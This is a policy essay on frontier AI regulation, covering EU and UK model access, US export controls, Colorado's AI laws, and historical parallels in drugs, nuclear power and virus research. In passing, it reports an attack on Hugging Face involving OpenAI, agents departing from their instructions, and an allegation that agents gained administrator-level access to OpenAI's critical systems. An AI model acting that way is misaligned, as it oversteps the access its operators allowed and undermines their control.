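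Uuk reports that a group of civil society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament wants the Commission to follow the requests with model evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. The group also objects that the strictest duties depend on the companies' own declarations, and wants the EU to build the capacity to check them. The signatories include Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher. Virkkunen has said only that the Commission can open investigations.

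Britain has tested a frontier model without having a frontier statute. Before August, the European Commission had a law but almost no access to the most advanced models. It had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about the company's Mythos model without obtaining access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. The UK's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos directly. Its main advantage was probably that developers valued its technical skill, which it acquired by testing frontier models and not by policing cars or chatbots. That is evidence against the stronger versions of the practical reading. But the institute's access depends on developers' goodwill, and a company could end it if the institute found something the company wanted to keep quiet.

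### Export controls and a voluntary accord

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, then lifted them within weeks. This was the fastest government action against a frontier developer, and it didn't rely on a law written for frontier AI. The department had a long record of restricting exports, including exports of advanced chips, and a legal power it could use without first winning in court. It had no record of enforcing rules on driver assistance, hiring software or chatbots, so such enforcement could not have frightened Anthropic.

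The episode would nearly refute the causal reading if Anthropic had been under a published safety duty. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the administration gave little or no justification for the controls. In a second article, it points out that the government can pull a model from the market without publishing its reasons, leaving the company with nothing specific to challenge in court.

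Cato's main worry is abuse of power, but the lack of standards also weakens deterrence. Becker's comparison of the expected penalty with the gain assumes that a company that follows the rules is safe from the penalty. If the government may punish it anyway, what matters is the difference that compliance makes:

(p₁ − p₂) × F > G

Here p₁ is the probability of a penalty if the company breaks the rule, and p₂ is the probability if it follows the rule. F and G are still the size of the penalty and the gain from a breach. Suppose a withdrawal would cost a developer $200 million, and it sees a 30 per cent chance of one if it skips its safety tests. If running the tests would remove that risk, they are worth $60 million to the company. If running them would still leave a 25 per cent chance, because officials might act for political or unexplained reasons, they are worth only $10 million. A developer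 that could save $20 million by skipping the tests would then do so, even though it greatly fears the government.

According to the Cato Institute, Emil Michael, vice chair of a White House task force on "super intelligence", has said the government will probably use export controls again against a company that doesn't "cooperate". Such a threat may well get developers to respond to officials, but it gives them a weaker reason to run a particular test unless they know officials count that test as cooperation.

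The administration has otherwise preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Cato's articles discuss a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that the White House and leading developers released at about that time. This is very probably the same document, though the articles never call it the accord. Cato lists four commitments, beginning with "robust internal controls", and mentions an external auditor and a board committee. Press accounts of the accord also mention both, and NDTV Profit's report of the signing counts four steps and has "Robust Internal Control" in its headline.

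The companies promise to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, give an internal team the authority to make those controls work, and pay an outside auditor to check both. A committee of independent directors is to supervise the team and read the audits. Cato likes the flexibility, especially that developers may choose auditors that no government has licensed. New York City's experience is a reason for less confidence in that feature, since employers there also chose their auditors and some declined to publish the audits they had paid for.

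The accord names no official who decides whether a company's controls are robust enough, and Cato can't tell what would happen if they weren't. It sees the FTC as a possible enforcer, because a company that publicly promises an audit and doesn't carry it out may be deceiving the public, which Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids. The FTC would then be applying to a frontier developer the same section that was the basis for the Rite Aid settlement. But a developer that never signed the accord would have made no such promise, and those that did sign could presumably withdraw.

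An FTC official confirmed to Reuters at the end of September that the agency had opened an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. Cato presents the inquiry as a response to the Hugging Face attack, but Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so something else may have prompted it. The agency has announced no charges. According to Cato, it also intends to pursue AI companies for ideological bias as a form of deception, which would make it harder for a developer to know which of its practices had led to a case.

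Bipartisan bills in Congress would create firmer duties, including audits, incident reports and evaluations before release, but none has become law. An executive order of December 2025 discourages states from regulating AI, but California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI despite it.

### What developers did differently

Developers now do some of what the frontier rules require, but they were doing part of it before the rules applied. OpenAI and xAI, for example, had published safety frameworks before SB 53 took effect. The law made it riskier for them to abandon or ignore those frameworks, but there is no sign yet that it made the frameworks stricter.

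OpenAI's changes since July are more substantial. It says it has strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports on the attack, and developed a way to identify agents that depart from their instructions. It might have done the same without any regulator. It announced some of these steps before California or the Commission had formally questioned it, it had called the attack a "warning shot", and it had customers, staff and its own computer systems to protect. Bonta's suit alleges that agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

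The clearest case of developers obeying a standing frontier rule is therefore OpenAI and Anthropic reporting incidents to the AI Office under the AI Act, though Virkkunen wanted more complete reports. It is a modest case. Reporting burdens a developer less than delaying a model does, so they might have complied even if they doubted the regulator. No government has yet used a standing frontier rule to make a developer hold back a model it wanted to release. Until one tries, supporters of the causal reading can fairly say that the rules haven't met the kind of resistance that a regulator's reputation is supposed to overcome. Their opponents can answer that the first rules fell short because of their definitions and dates, which a legislature can change even if no regulator has won a case against a carmaker.

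## What regulating present systems adds to frontier regulation, and what it costs

According to the practical reading of the precondition claim, a government that enforces rules on hiring software or chatbots today will be better equipped to regulate frontier developers later. Some of what it builds would carry over, but much of it would need so much rework that legislators might as well start again. Rules on present-day deployments also use up money and political goodwill. In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. It replaced the law two years later without ever enforcing it, and may still have to defend the replacement in court.

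### What a frontier regulator could reuse

| Asset | Usable as it is | To rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Skill in obtaining records, reading logs and questioning engineers | Knowledge of how to test models for dangerous capabilities |
| Incident reporting | Intake systems, deadlines, protection for people who report | The list of events that count, including near misses |
| Audit methods | Rules on auditors' independence, record-keeping and publication | The tests and the pass marks |
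| Legal definitions | Very little | Which systems, companies and events the law covers |
| Court precedents | Rulings on access to evidence and on forced disclosure | Rulings on harm that has not happened yet |
| Political coalitions | Support for testing and outside audits | Support for delaying or withholding a model |

Trained staff are the most transferable thing that regulating present systems produces. An investigator who reconstructed Autopilot crashes from data logs could probably learn to read an AI agent's logs, and she already knows how to get records from a reluctant company. She would still need a biologist to tell her whether a model's answers would help someone make a pathogen. If she moves to frontier work, her agency has to find someone else to investigate cars. Governments can also hire people directly for frontier testing, as Britain has done at its AI Security Institute.

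A system for receiving incident reports could also serve both purposes, since someone has to log each report and ask the company for details whatever the hazard. But the reporting trigger has to change, because NHTSA's standing order applies after a crash, while the most important frontier incidents may be ones that haven't hurt anyone yet. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it fell outside SB 53.

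Rules that keep auditors independent would suit both today's deployed systems and frontier models, but a test designed for one wouldn't suit the other. A bias audit needs a definition of fairness, and *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical ones, many of them incompatible with one another. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A program that selects exactly the qualified applicants makes no mistakes, yet its impact ratio for women (their selection rate divided by the men's) is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6, well below the 0.8 rule of thumb. To raise the ratio to 1, it would have to reject qualified men or accept unqualified women. New York City chose the impact ratio and wrote it into its rules. A frontier regulator will have to decide how much help with a dangerous task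 is too much, and the impact ratio can't be used to set that limit.

Legal definitions carry over least to frontier regulation. Colorado's new law covers technology that processes personal data to help make decisions about individuals, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). A chatbot that explains how to grow a virus falls outside the law because it makes no decision about anyone.

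Even two states' rules on the same hiring tool may not match. California's and Colorado's rules on automated decisions both start on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that California doesn't cover a tool if a human reviewer understands its output, weighs it with other information and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado covers a tool if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Suppose an employer gives a program's score 30 per cent of the weight, less than the interview, and leaves the decision to a competent manager. The employer would probably have no duties under California's or New York City's rules, but it would have them in Colorado if the score changed who got the job. The drafters of a frontier law can't copy the wording of these rules, but they can learn from them how easily a company might change its practices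 to fall outside a definition.

Court rulings could help or hurt a frontier regulator. The British High Court helped any British regulator that wants documents from a technology company when it dismissed the challenge to Ofcom's demand for data. In the United States, federal courts have blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California because they could suppress parody and satire, as Curl and Rozenshtein report. A developer that didn't want to publish its safety framework might well cite such cases. Other disputes settle very little, such as xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on nudification tools as a restriction on speech. The court refused to suspend the law mainly because xAI had waited too long to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed.

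### Laws that later legislators can amend

Tokson and colleagues think the difficult step is getting AI onto the legislative agenda, and that a political culture that recognises one AI risk will be more open to recognising another. Legislators can then amend the first law when a new threat appears. The first law may also help directly. A rule against biased or toxic output might require the government to screen models before release, which would let officials look for dangerous ones. Companies facing liability for driverless cars could learn to test carefully in new settings. Fear of catastrophe may also help efforts to regulate present systems, by bringing AI regulation money, attention and supporters who care little about discrimination or privacy.

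This argument depends heavily on which law comes first. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin call for regulating AI as a technology, from the research stage onwards, in addition to any rules for particular uses. They think the legal doctrines for existing technologies are poorly suited to highly capable AI. Screening a general model for toxic output would be a first step towards this kind of regulation, because officials would already be examining a frontier developer's product. Local Law 144 would not be a first step, because it requires employers to publish impact ratios, and lawmakers would have to rewrite it completely to make OpenAI test for knowledge of pathogens. The argument therefore supports the practical reading better for systems like Grok than for hiring software or cars.

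California's privacy law shows amendment working for a smaller change. Legislators amended it to clarify that it protects personal information in an AI system's output, according to Curl and Rozenshtein. Regulators then wrote the rules on automated decisions that start in January, filling in what Zweifel-Keegan calls "essentially a placeholder". But these rules keep the old law's limits, so they apply only to businesses with more than about $28 million in yearly revenue, data on at least 100,000 people or households, or most of their revenue from selling or sharing data. OpenAI is easily large enough to be covered, but a privacy law would be an odd place to require developers to check whether a model can write malware.

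Early choices can also hinder later ones. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, observes that governments have often responded to unexpected events by using existing institutions and legal texts, because this is quicker than developing new ones. But institutions are hard to change, and she suggests that building one for the purpose may be quicker and cheaper than altering an old one. If New York handed frontier supervision to DCWP because it already deals with AI, the agency might continue to wait for complaints before acting.

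### Regulatory debt and the brokers' regulator

Ramzanali and Lenhart have less faith in small steps. They borrow an idea from the programmer Ward Cunningham, who coined the term "technical debt" in 1992. Programmers take on technical debt when they ship messy code to meet a deadline. Each new feature then takes more work to add, until they have to stop and rewrite the underlying code. In the same way, a government takes on regulatory debt when it relies on laws written for other purposes and industries instead of passing laws suited to a new technology.

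Gaps in US technology regulation go back decades. Congress wrote principles of fair data use into the Privacy Act of 1974 but applied them only to federal agencies. In 1988 it protected video rental records, after a reporter had obtained those of a Supreme Court nominee. When the internet became a business in the 1990s, the FTC used its general powers to fill the gap. AI models now learn from data that companies collected under these patchy rules, and they reach the public through search engines and app stores whose owners faced little regulation. Ramzanali and Lenhart object that the new frontier laws treat AI policy as an addition to a coherent regulatory regime, run by a public body with deep technical and legal capacity, which the country does not have.

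Ramzanali and Lenhart illustrate this with a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American securities brokers. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all praised the proposal. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA can't work alone. It enforces laws that Congress passed, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees and approves its work. Federal courts have tied FINRA's legitimacy to that supervision. Even with that supervision, the campaign group Better Markets finds little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately, and it expects an AI version without an agency behind it to be weaker still.

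FINRA is a good argument against leaving frontier developers to regulate themselves, but a weaker argument that present AI systems must be regulated first. FINRA operates under securities law, which governs the same brokers. The equivalent for AI would be a federal statute on frontier developers and an agency to enforce it, and Congress could create both without first regulating hiring software. Much of the debt that Ramzanali and Lenhart describe also consists of missing rules on data and market power rather than weak enforcement against AI already in use.

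California's suit against OpenAI is a better test of how much the debt matters. Attorney General Bonta is relying on older law, which is the kind of workaround Ramzanali and Lenhart have in mind. This leaves the penalty highly uncertain, but it let the state sue over an attack that its frontier law didn't cover.

Ramzanali and Lenhart concede that laws for a few frontier companies "may be necessary today", but they want any such law to also start reducing the debt, ideally through a new expert agency responsible for safety testing, competition and data protection. This is an argument for regulating present systems and frontier developers together, which is weaker than the claim that one is a precondition for the other. They also accept that programmers can reasonably take on some debt to have a working product today, and by the same reasoning, people who expect dangerous models soon will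 want governments to take on more of it.

### Colorado's two AI laws

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, required companies to take reasonable care that AI used in decisions such as hiring, lending and admissions did not discriminate. It was due to take effect in February 2026. In August 2025 Governor Jared Polis called a special session in which legislators postponed it to June 2026, according to StateScoop.

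On 9 April 2026 xAI sued to stop Colorado's AI Act. Its main complaint, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), was that developers would have to re-engineer their models' output to match viewpoints the state preferred. Two weeks later the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on xAI's side. It alleged that Colorado violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences between groups while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. This was the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under President Trump's executive order of December 2025.

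Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the case while legislators reconsidered the law. On 27 April a magistrate judge ruled out penalties for anything companies did until two weeks after a decision on xAI's planned request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Sponsors introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. The Senate passed it by 34 to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May. Robert Rodriguez, the senator behind both laws, called the first one "pretty aggressive", as CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reports.

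Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists the duties legislators removed. The table sets those duties beside the frontier rules they most resemble.

| Duty | Under the 2026 law | Closest frontier duty |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Removed | Reducing the risk of catastrophe |
| Risk management programme | Removed | Safety framework |
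| Yearly impact assessment | Removed | Testing before release |
| Report to the attorney general within 90 days | Removed | Incident report |
| Notice, explanation and human review for the person affected | Required | None |

Legislators removed the duties that would have given officials practice for regulating frontier AI. They also dropped a defence for companies that followed a recognised risk framework, found their own violations, for example by red teaming, and fixed them. That defence would have rewarded the kind of testing that Tokson and colleagues hope will serve both purposes.

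The remaining duties may still help people whom a program turns down for a job or a loan, and the new law does not exempt small businesses. But its penalties are weak. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). If he thinks a violation can be corrected, he must first give the company 60 days to correct it. A company with a correctable violation can therefore wait for his letter before complying, so its expected fine is close to zero even if he is vigilant.

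Nobody knows yet when enforcement will begin. Grande (2026), in *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, reports that Colorado adopted final rules in late November, a month after business groups urged Weiser to revisit his draft. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from the rules' adoption to seek an injunction, and that Weiser can't enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on its motion. The company may decide not to file.

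By December 2026 Colorado had therefore spent two and a half years on AI discrimination without bringing a case under either law. Some companies had prepared for impact assessments that the state no longer plans to require. Weiser's staff gained experience in drafting AI rules, but they didn't investigate any company under them or win a ruling that a frontier regulator could cite. Colorado's experience shows that a state can face much of the political opposition to regulating present-day AI before it gets any of the benefits of enforcement. This doesn't refute the practical reading, which is about those benefits.

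The challenge to Colorado's law may also hurt other states. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* connects the Justice Department's intervention with a wider federal effort against state AI laws, including a litigation task force and a national legislative framework published in March 2026. Some of the arguments against Colorado's law could also be used against frontier laws. xAI claimed that Colorado's law violated free speech and burdened trade between states, and a developer could say the same of a law that makes it publish a safety framework for models it sells nationwide. The equal protection argument would hardly affect SB 53, which imposes no duty to prevent unequal outcomes between groups. A ruling by a trial court in Colorado would not bind judges in California, though they might find it persuasive.

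Congress could do more damage through pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. Curl and Rozenshtein complain that the media call all of them "AI legislation", whether they concern deepfakes, biased decisions or rogue systems. A federal law that overrode everything under that label would remove frontier rules along with Colorado's. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared privately with lawmakers. It would have overridden state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of it. There is no sign that Colorado prompted the draft, and with so many state bills, supporters of pre-emption could complain of conflicting rules even if Colorado had never legislated.

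### Whether the two causes compete for attention

Critics of frontier regulation often worry that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms already happening. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Two experiments were in the United States, and one was split between the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential risk. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

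Headlines about existential risk raised participants' rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Their rating for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first and 0.12 in the third, although the smaller rise could be due to chance once Hoes and Gilardi correct for the number of hypotheses they tested. Participants in the third experiment also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

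One result did suggest that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of those would pass the usual 5 per cent test by chance even if none were true. After correction for the number of hypotheses, the p-value was 0.051, just above the threshold. The third experiment had more participants and found a non-significant difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction.

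This is fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't stop the public from caring about bias or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about governments, because an official who spends a week on frontier models can't spend that week on hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, raises a similar reservation about agendas, funding and expertise. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. The EU postponed its duties on hiring software but not those on frontier developers, which is consistent with their argument, though legislators may simply have wanted to spare employers.

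*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a 2025 philosophical analysis, questions whether talk of extinction caused the excitement and investment that supposedly draw attention away from present harms. ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which then made people worry about catastrophe. But the paper accepts that technology executives could distract from current harms by resisting regulation while promoting self-regulation. An industry body like FINRA, but with no agency overseeing it, might have that effect.

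Campaigners for frontier rules may even need to talk about present harms to win public support. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public pressure, and that concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships or mental health. They support this with a test of messages on 1,063 people. A parent alarmed about chatbots may well back outside testing of OpenAI's models, but it is less obvious that she would back a limit on how powerful the models can become.

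### Agreement on policies without agreement on reasons

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) propose that people who worry about present harms and people who worry about advanced AI cooperate without settling their dispute. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same rule for different reasons. Such agreements suit disputes that delay urgent practical work and that nobody expects to resolve soon. They suggest policies against AI-driven disinformation, limits on military AI and norms for publishing risky research.

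They also think open quarrels are harmful, because officials may come to treat a divided field as competing interest groups. In their account, nanotechnology researchers lost influence in this way after a bitter public debate in 2003, while scientists who agreed on opposing missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s helped make possible the 1972 treaty limiting them. These examples are suggestive at best, since many other things affected both outcomes. Some critics of existential-risk talk might also refuse to cooperate. DAIR's reply to the 2023 open letter treated the focus on hypothetical risks as part of the problem.

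Colorado's 2026 bill shows that a broad coalition is possible. The American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado testified for the bill, according to a hearing record of the Colorado General Assembly (2026), and almost every legislator voted for it. But it was the weaker law, and few members of the coalition had to accept a duty that would keep a product off the market.

Stix and Maas recognise that such agreements may collapse when circumstances change, or may rest on a phrase like "responsible AI development" that doesn't commit anyone to anything. They advise tying each agreement to a concrete policy, such as a certification scheme with specified safety tests. A civil rights group and a biosecurity group could both support giving independent auditors access to companies' models. They would probably disagree about whether the auditors should begin with hiring tools or pathogen risks, and if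 the statute didn't specify, the outcome would depend on the agency's budget.

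## Whether other safety regimes began with lesser hazards

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for binding rules on AI like those for cars, airplanes and drugs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI*. If the precondition claim reflects how regulation generally works, strong regimes of that kind should have grown out of success with smaller problems. American drug regulation seems to fit, since it began with labels and later moved on to clinical trials, but civil nuclear power looks like a counterexample. In overseeing research that makes viruses more dangerous, the US government had decades of experience with lesser hazards and still struggled to control the worst ones.

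### Drugs, from labels to clinical trials

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned adulterated and misbranded medicines from interstate trade. Makers also had to disclose certain ingredients on the label, such as alcohol, morphine or cocaine. They didn't have to test a new drug or get permission to sell it. The Bureau of Chemistry, the forerunner of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had to find offending products on the market and prove its case in court.

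In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Johnson* that the 1906 Pure Food and Drug Act covered false statements about a medicine's ingredients, but not a false claim that it cured cancer. Congress outlawed false claims of cures the next year, but the government had to prove that the seller meant to defraud people, so a seller who said he believed in his remedy was fairly safe. A bill to replace the Act reached Congress in 1933 and made little progress for years.

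In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company had checked the mixture's flavour and appearance but not its toxicity, and more than 100 people died. FDA inspectors traced most of the remaining stock through pharmacies, doctors and patients' homes. They could seize it only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which wrongly implied that it contained alcohol. If the company had called it a solution, the sale would have been legal. The FDA had the staff to find the product but almost no authority over it. California similarly had almost no authority under SB 53 over the attack on Hugging Face.

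Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the following June. The Act required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The drug could go on sale if the agency did not object within 60 days, a period it could extend to 180.

Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, used that power in 1960 and 1961, when the company Richardson-Merrell wanted to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Kelsey repeatedly judged the company's evidence inadequate, and each new submission restarted the review period. The drug was still awaiting approval in November 1961, when doctors linked it to severe birth defects. It harmed about 10,000 children worldwide but few in the United States, although the company had given samples to more than 1,000 American doctors, supposedly for testing.

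The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of October 1962 required companies to prove in well-controlled studies that a drug worked. They also ended automatic approval, so a company had to wait until the FDA approved its drug. When the agency applied the new standard to about 3,400 products it had allowed onto the market since 1938, it found more than 1,000 ineffective. But the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the amendments had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without making them better.

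### Capacity and disaster

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter gives the FDA's officials much of the credit for this growth in power. His *Reputation and Power* (2010) describes how the agency built up its scientific staff and its reputation with doctors and the public in the decades before 1962. Its medical officers were already considering whether drugs worked, because a risk that is acceptable in a cure for pneumonia is unacceptable in a useless pill. On this account, the 1962 act partly wrote existing practice into law, and Kelsey's caution was typical of the office she had joined.

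Disasters explain the timing better. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices since 1959, and other senators had badly weakened his bill by the time the thalidomide story reached American newspapers in July 1962. Three months later, Congress passed a stronger law that required proof that drugs work. This was an odd remedy for thalidomide, which was a failure of safety. The requirement came from people who had wanted it before the disaster brought them the votes to pass it.

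Carpenter's account is good evidence for the practical reading of the precondition claim, because reviewers who had learned to judge safety could then judge efficacy. It is much weaker evidence for the causal reading. Congress gave the FDA its gatekeeping power in 1938 because the labelling law had done little to stop quack remedies, not as a reward for success with labels.

Licensing for some of the riskiest medicines began four years before labelling for ordinary ones, and under a different agency, which also complicates the order suggested by the three famous dates. In 1901, contaminated diphtheria antitoxin killed 13 children in St Louis. The next year Congress passed the Biologics Control Act, which required makers of vaccines and antitoxins to obtain a federal licence and to let officials inspect their premises.

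Regulation after a disaster is common in American history. The Los Angeles Times notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission was created in 1934, five years after the stock market crashed. The federal government did not regulate coal dust until 1969, although doctors had identified black lung in the mid-nineteenth century. A government that followed this pattern with frontier AI would act only after a serious accident, and it might not get the chance to legislate afterward that Congress had after the Elixir Sulfanilamide poisonings.

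In drug regulation, much of the experience gained with lesser hazards probably carried over to greater ones, since the same agency dealt with many of the same companies throughout. In AI, regulating Grok is a closer parallel than regulating hiring software, because the company that deploys Grok also develops frontier models.

### Reactors before radium

The lesser hazards of radiation were well known before anyone built a reactor. In the 1920s, women who painted watch dials with luminous radium shaped their brushes with their lips, and many became ill or died. No federal agency set binding limits on their exposure at the time. In 1941, a committee of scientists and officials published a limit for radium in workers' bodies, but it was only advice.

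Five years later the United States took complete control of a much greater hazard. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and gave the government a monopoly on the material for bombs and reactors. A second Act, in 1954, let private companies build and run nuclear plants if they got a permit to start construction and a licence to operate the finished plant.

Neither Act gave the AEC power over radium, the substance that had poisoned the dial painters. States regulated it, with varying strictness, until 2005, when Congress gave the federal government general authority over radium sources. By then the federal government had been licensing nuclear power stations for half a century.

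This contradicts the idea that governments must master a lesser hazard before they can control a greater one. Advice on radium did help, because scientists on the wartime bomb project used the 1941 limit as a starting point for protecting workers from plutonium. But that limit came from research and from the dial painters' illnesses, so a government could have had that knowledge without winning a case against a watch company.

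The AEC also had advantages that no frontier AI regulator has. The government had developed the technology itself, in secret, so there was no established industry to resist control. Private companies could not own reactor fuel until 1964 and had to get it from the AEC, so the agency hardly needed a reputation for toughness. The companies also needed help with insurance, and in 1957 Congress capped the total liability for a nuclear accident at $560 million. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, built their own models and had millions of customers before any government had binding powers over them.

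### Early control that was not good control

Congress had told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to promote nuclear power and to keep it safe. The two aims conflicted almost at once. In 1956 a group of companies applied to build an experimental reactor called Fermi 1 near Monroe, Michigan, within about 30 miles of Detroit. The AEC's own safety advisers warned that June that there wasn't enough information to be confident the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC at first refused to publish the warning, and in August it issued the construction permit.

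Labour unions sued, but the Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961, partly because the AEC would have to make another safety finding before the reactor could operate. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and part of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt. The AEC had already set aside its advisers' doubts, so Detroit's safety had depended on the reactor's other defences.

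The AEC probably knew more about reactors than any other body in the world. Its trouble was that it also wanted the industry to grow, and refusing a license would have slowed that growth. By the early 1970s its critics included some of its own staff, who doubted that emergency cooling systems would work. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC. In January 1975 a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, while another agency took over promoting nuclear power.

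Separating the roles left some problems unsolved. The NRC inherited many of the AEC's staff and habits. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated concluded that the NRC, as then organised, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety. By then the United States had had strict legal control over reactors for 25 years.

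A frontier regulator could face a similar conflict. OpenAI has proposed making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the main American overseer of AI. The Los Angeles Times doubts that the center could be independent, because nearly every AI company belongs to a NIST consortium on AI standards. Consortium membership is a much looser tie than the AEC's duty to promote the nuclear industry. But if the center's testers rely on the companies' cooperation, it may, like the AEC, find it hard to refuse them.

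### Research on more dangerous viruses

Gain-of-function research here means experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or help it spread more easily. It became controversial in 2011, when two teams announced that they had altered a bird flu virus to pass through the air between ferrets. Supporters say such work can show which natural viruses to watch, while critics fear that an altered virus could escape and start a pandemic.

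American officials had plenty of experience with milder biological risks before they wrote rules for gain-of-function research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most of the country's academic biomedical research, issued safety guidelines for genetic engineering in 1976, and later laws required laboratories to register if they kept certain dangerous pathogens. The rules for gain-of-function research still changed repeatedly.

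| Date | US policy | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Pause on new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Federally funded work |
| December 2017 | End of the pause; expert review of proposals that could create more dangerous pandemic pathogens | Work funded by the health department |
| May 2024 | A broader policy, due to start in May 2025 | Federally funded work |
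| May 2025 | Presidential order that suspends funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and calls for a replacement for the 2024 policy | Federally funded work, with a plan to follow for other research |

The 2014 pause on gain-of-function research applied only to federal funding, so privately funded laboratories could carry on. The NIH also exempted 10 of the 21 projects that the pause first stopped. President Trump's order of May 2025 came one day before the 2024 policy on this research was due to take effect, and officials had to start again on rules that had taken years to write.

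Experience with the 1976 guidelines did not produce a settled regime for the most dangerous experiments, so success with a lesser hazard is evidently not enough. This counts against the hope that a government will move on to the harder problem once it has dealt with the easier one, though it doesn't refute the precondition claim, which says only that such success is necessary. Like the AEC, the NIH had two roles, because it paid for much of the research it was supposed to restrain.

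### A virus ban as practice for AI

In 2022 a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss the dangers of AI, made a proposal close to the precondition claim. The commenter said that people who hoped to regulate artificial general intelligence should first try to win a ban on gain-of-function research, which the commenter thought would be much easier. They would gain valuable experience if they succeeded, the commenter argued, and failure would at least cure "foolish optimists" of their faith in regulation sooner.

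One reply was that the virus ban might be the harder of the two. The NIH had overseen biological research for decades and did not like listening to outsiders. No agency had comparable control over AI, and officials were asking experts what to do. That was a fair point in 2022 but is somewhat weaker now, because the EU's AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute have since begun work on frontier models, though neither funds them as the NIH funds virology. In AI, the strongest resistance is likely to come from the companies, which have far more money than virologists do.

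A sceptic in the same exchange asked what an AI ban would prohibit. The sceptic argued that an office that approved programs would need staff who could recognise a dangerous one, while an office that looked for lawbreakers might see only what people did in public. Laws against murder wouldn't help if a developer sincerely believed that its system was harmless. The commenter who had mentioned the NIH's resistance answered that overseeing AI should be much easier than overseeing finance. If each project cost more than $1 billion, there might be fewer than 20 firms in the Western world to watch, and they would have reason to report rivals that cheated. The commenter conceded that regulation would probably achieve little if as many people could build such systems as can run a hedge fund.

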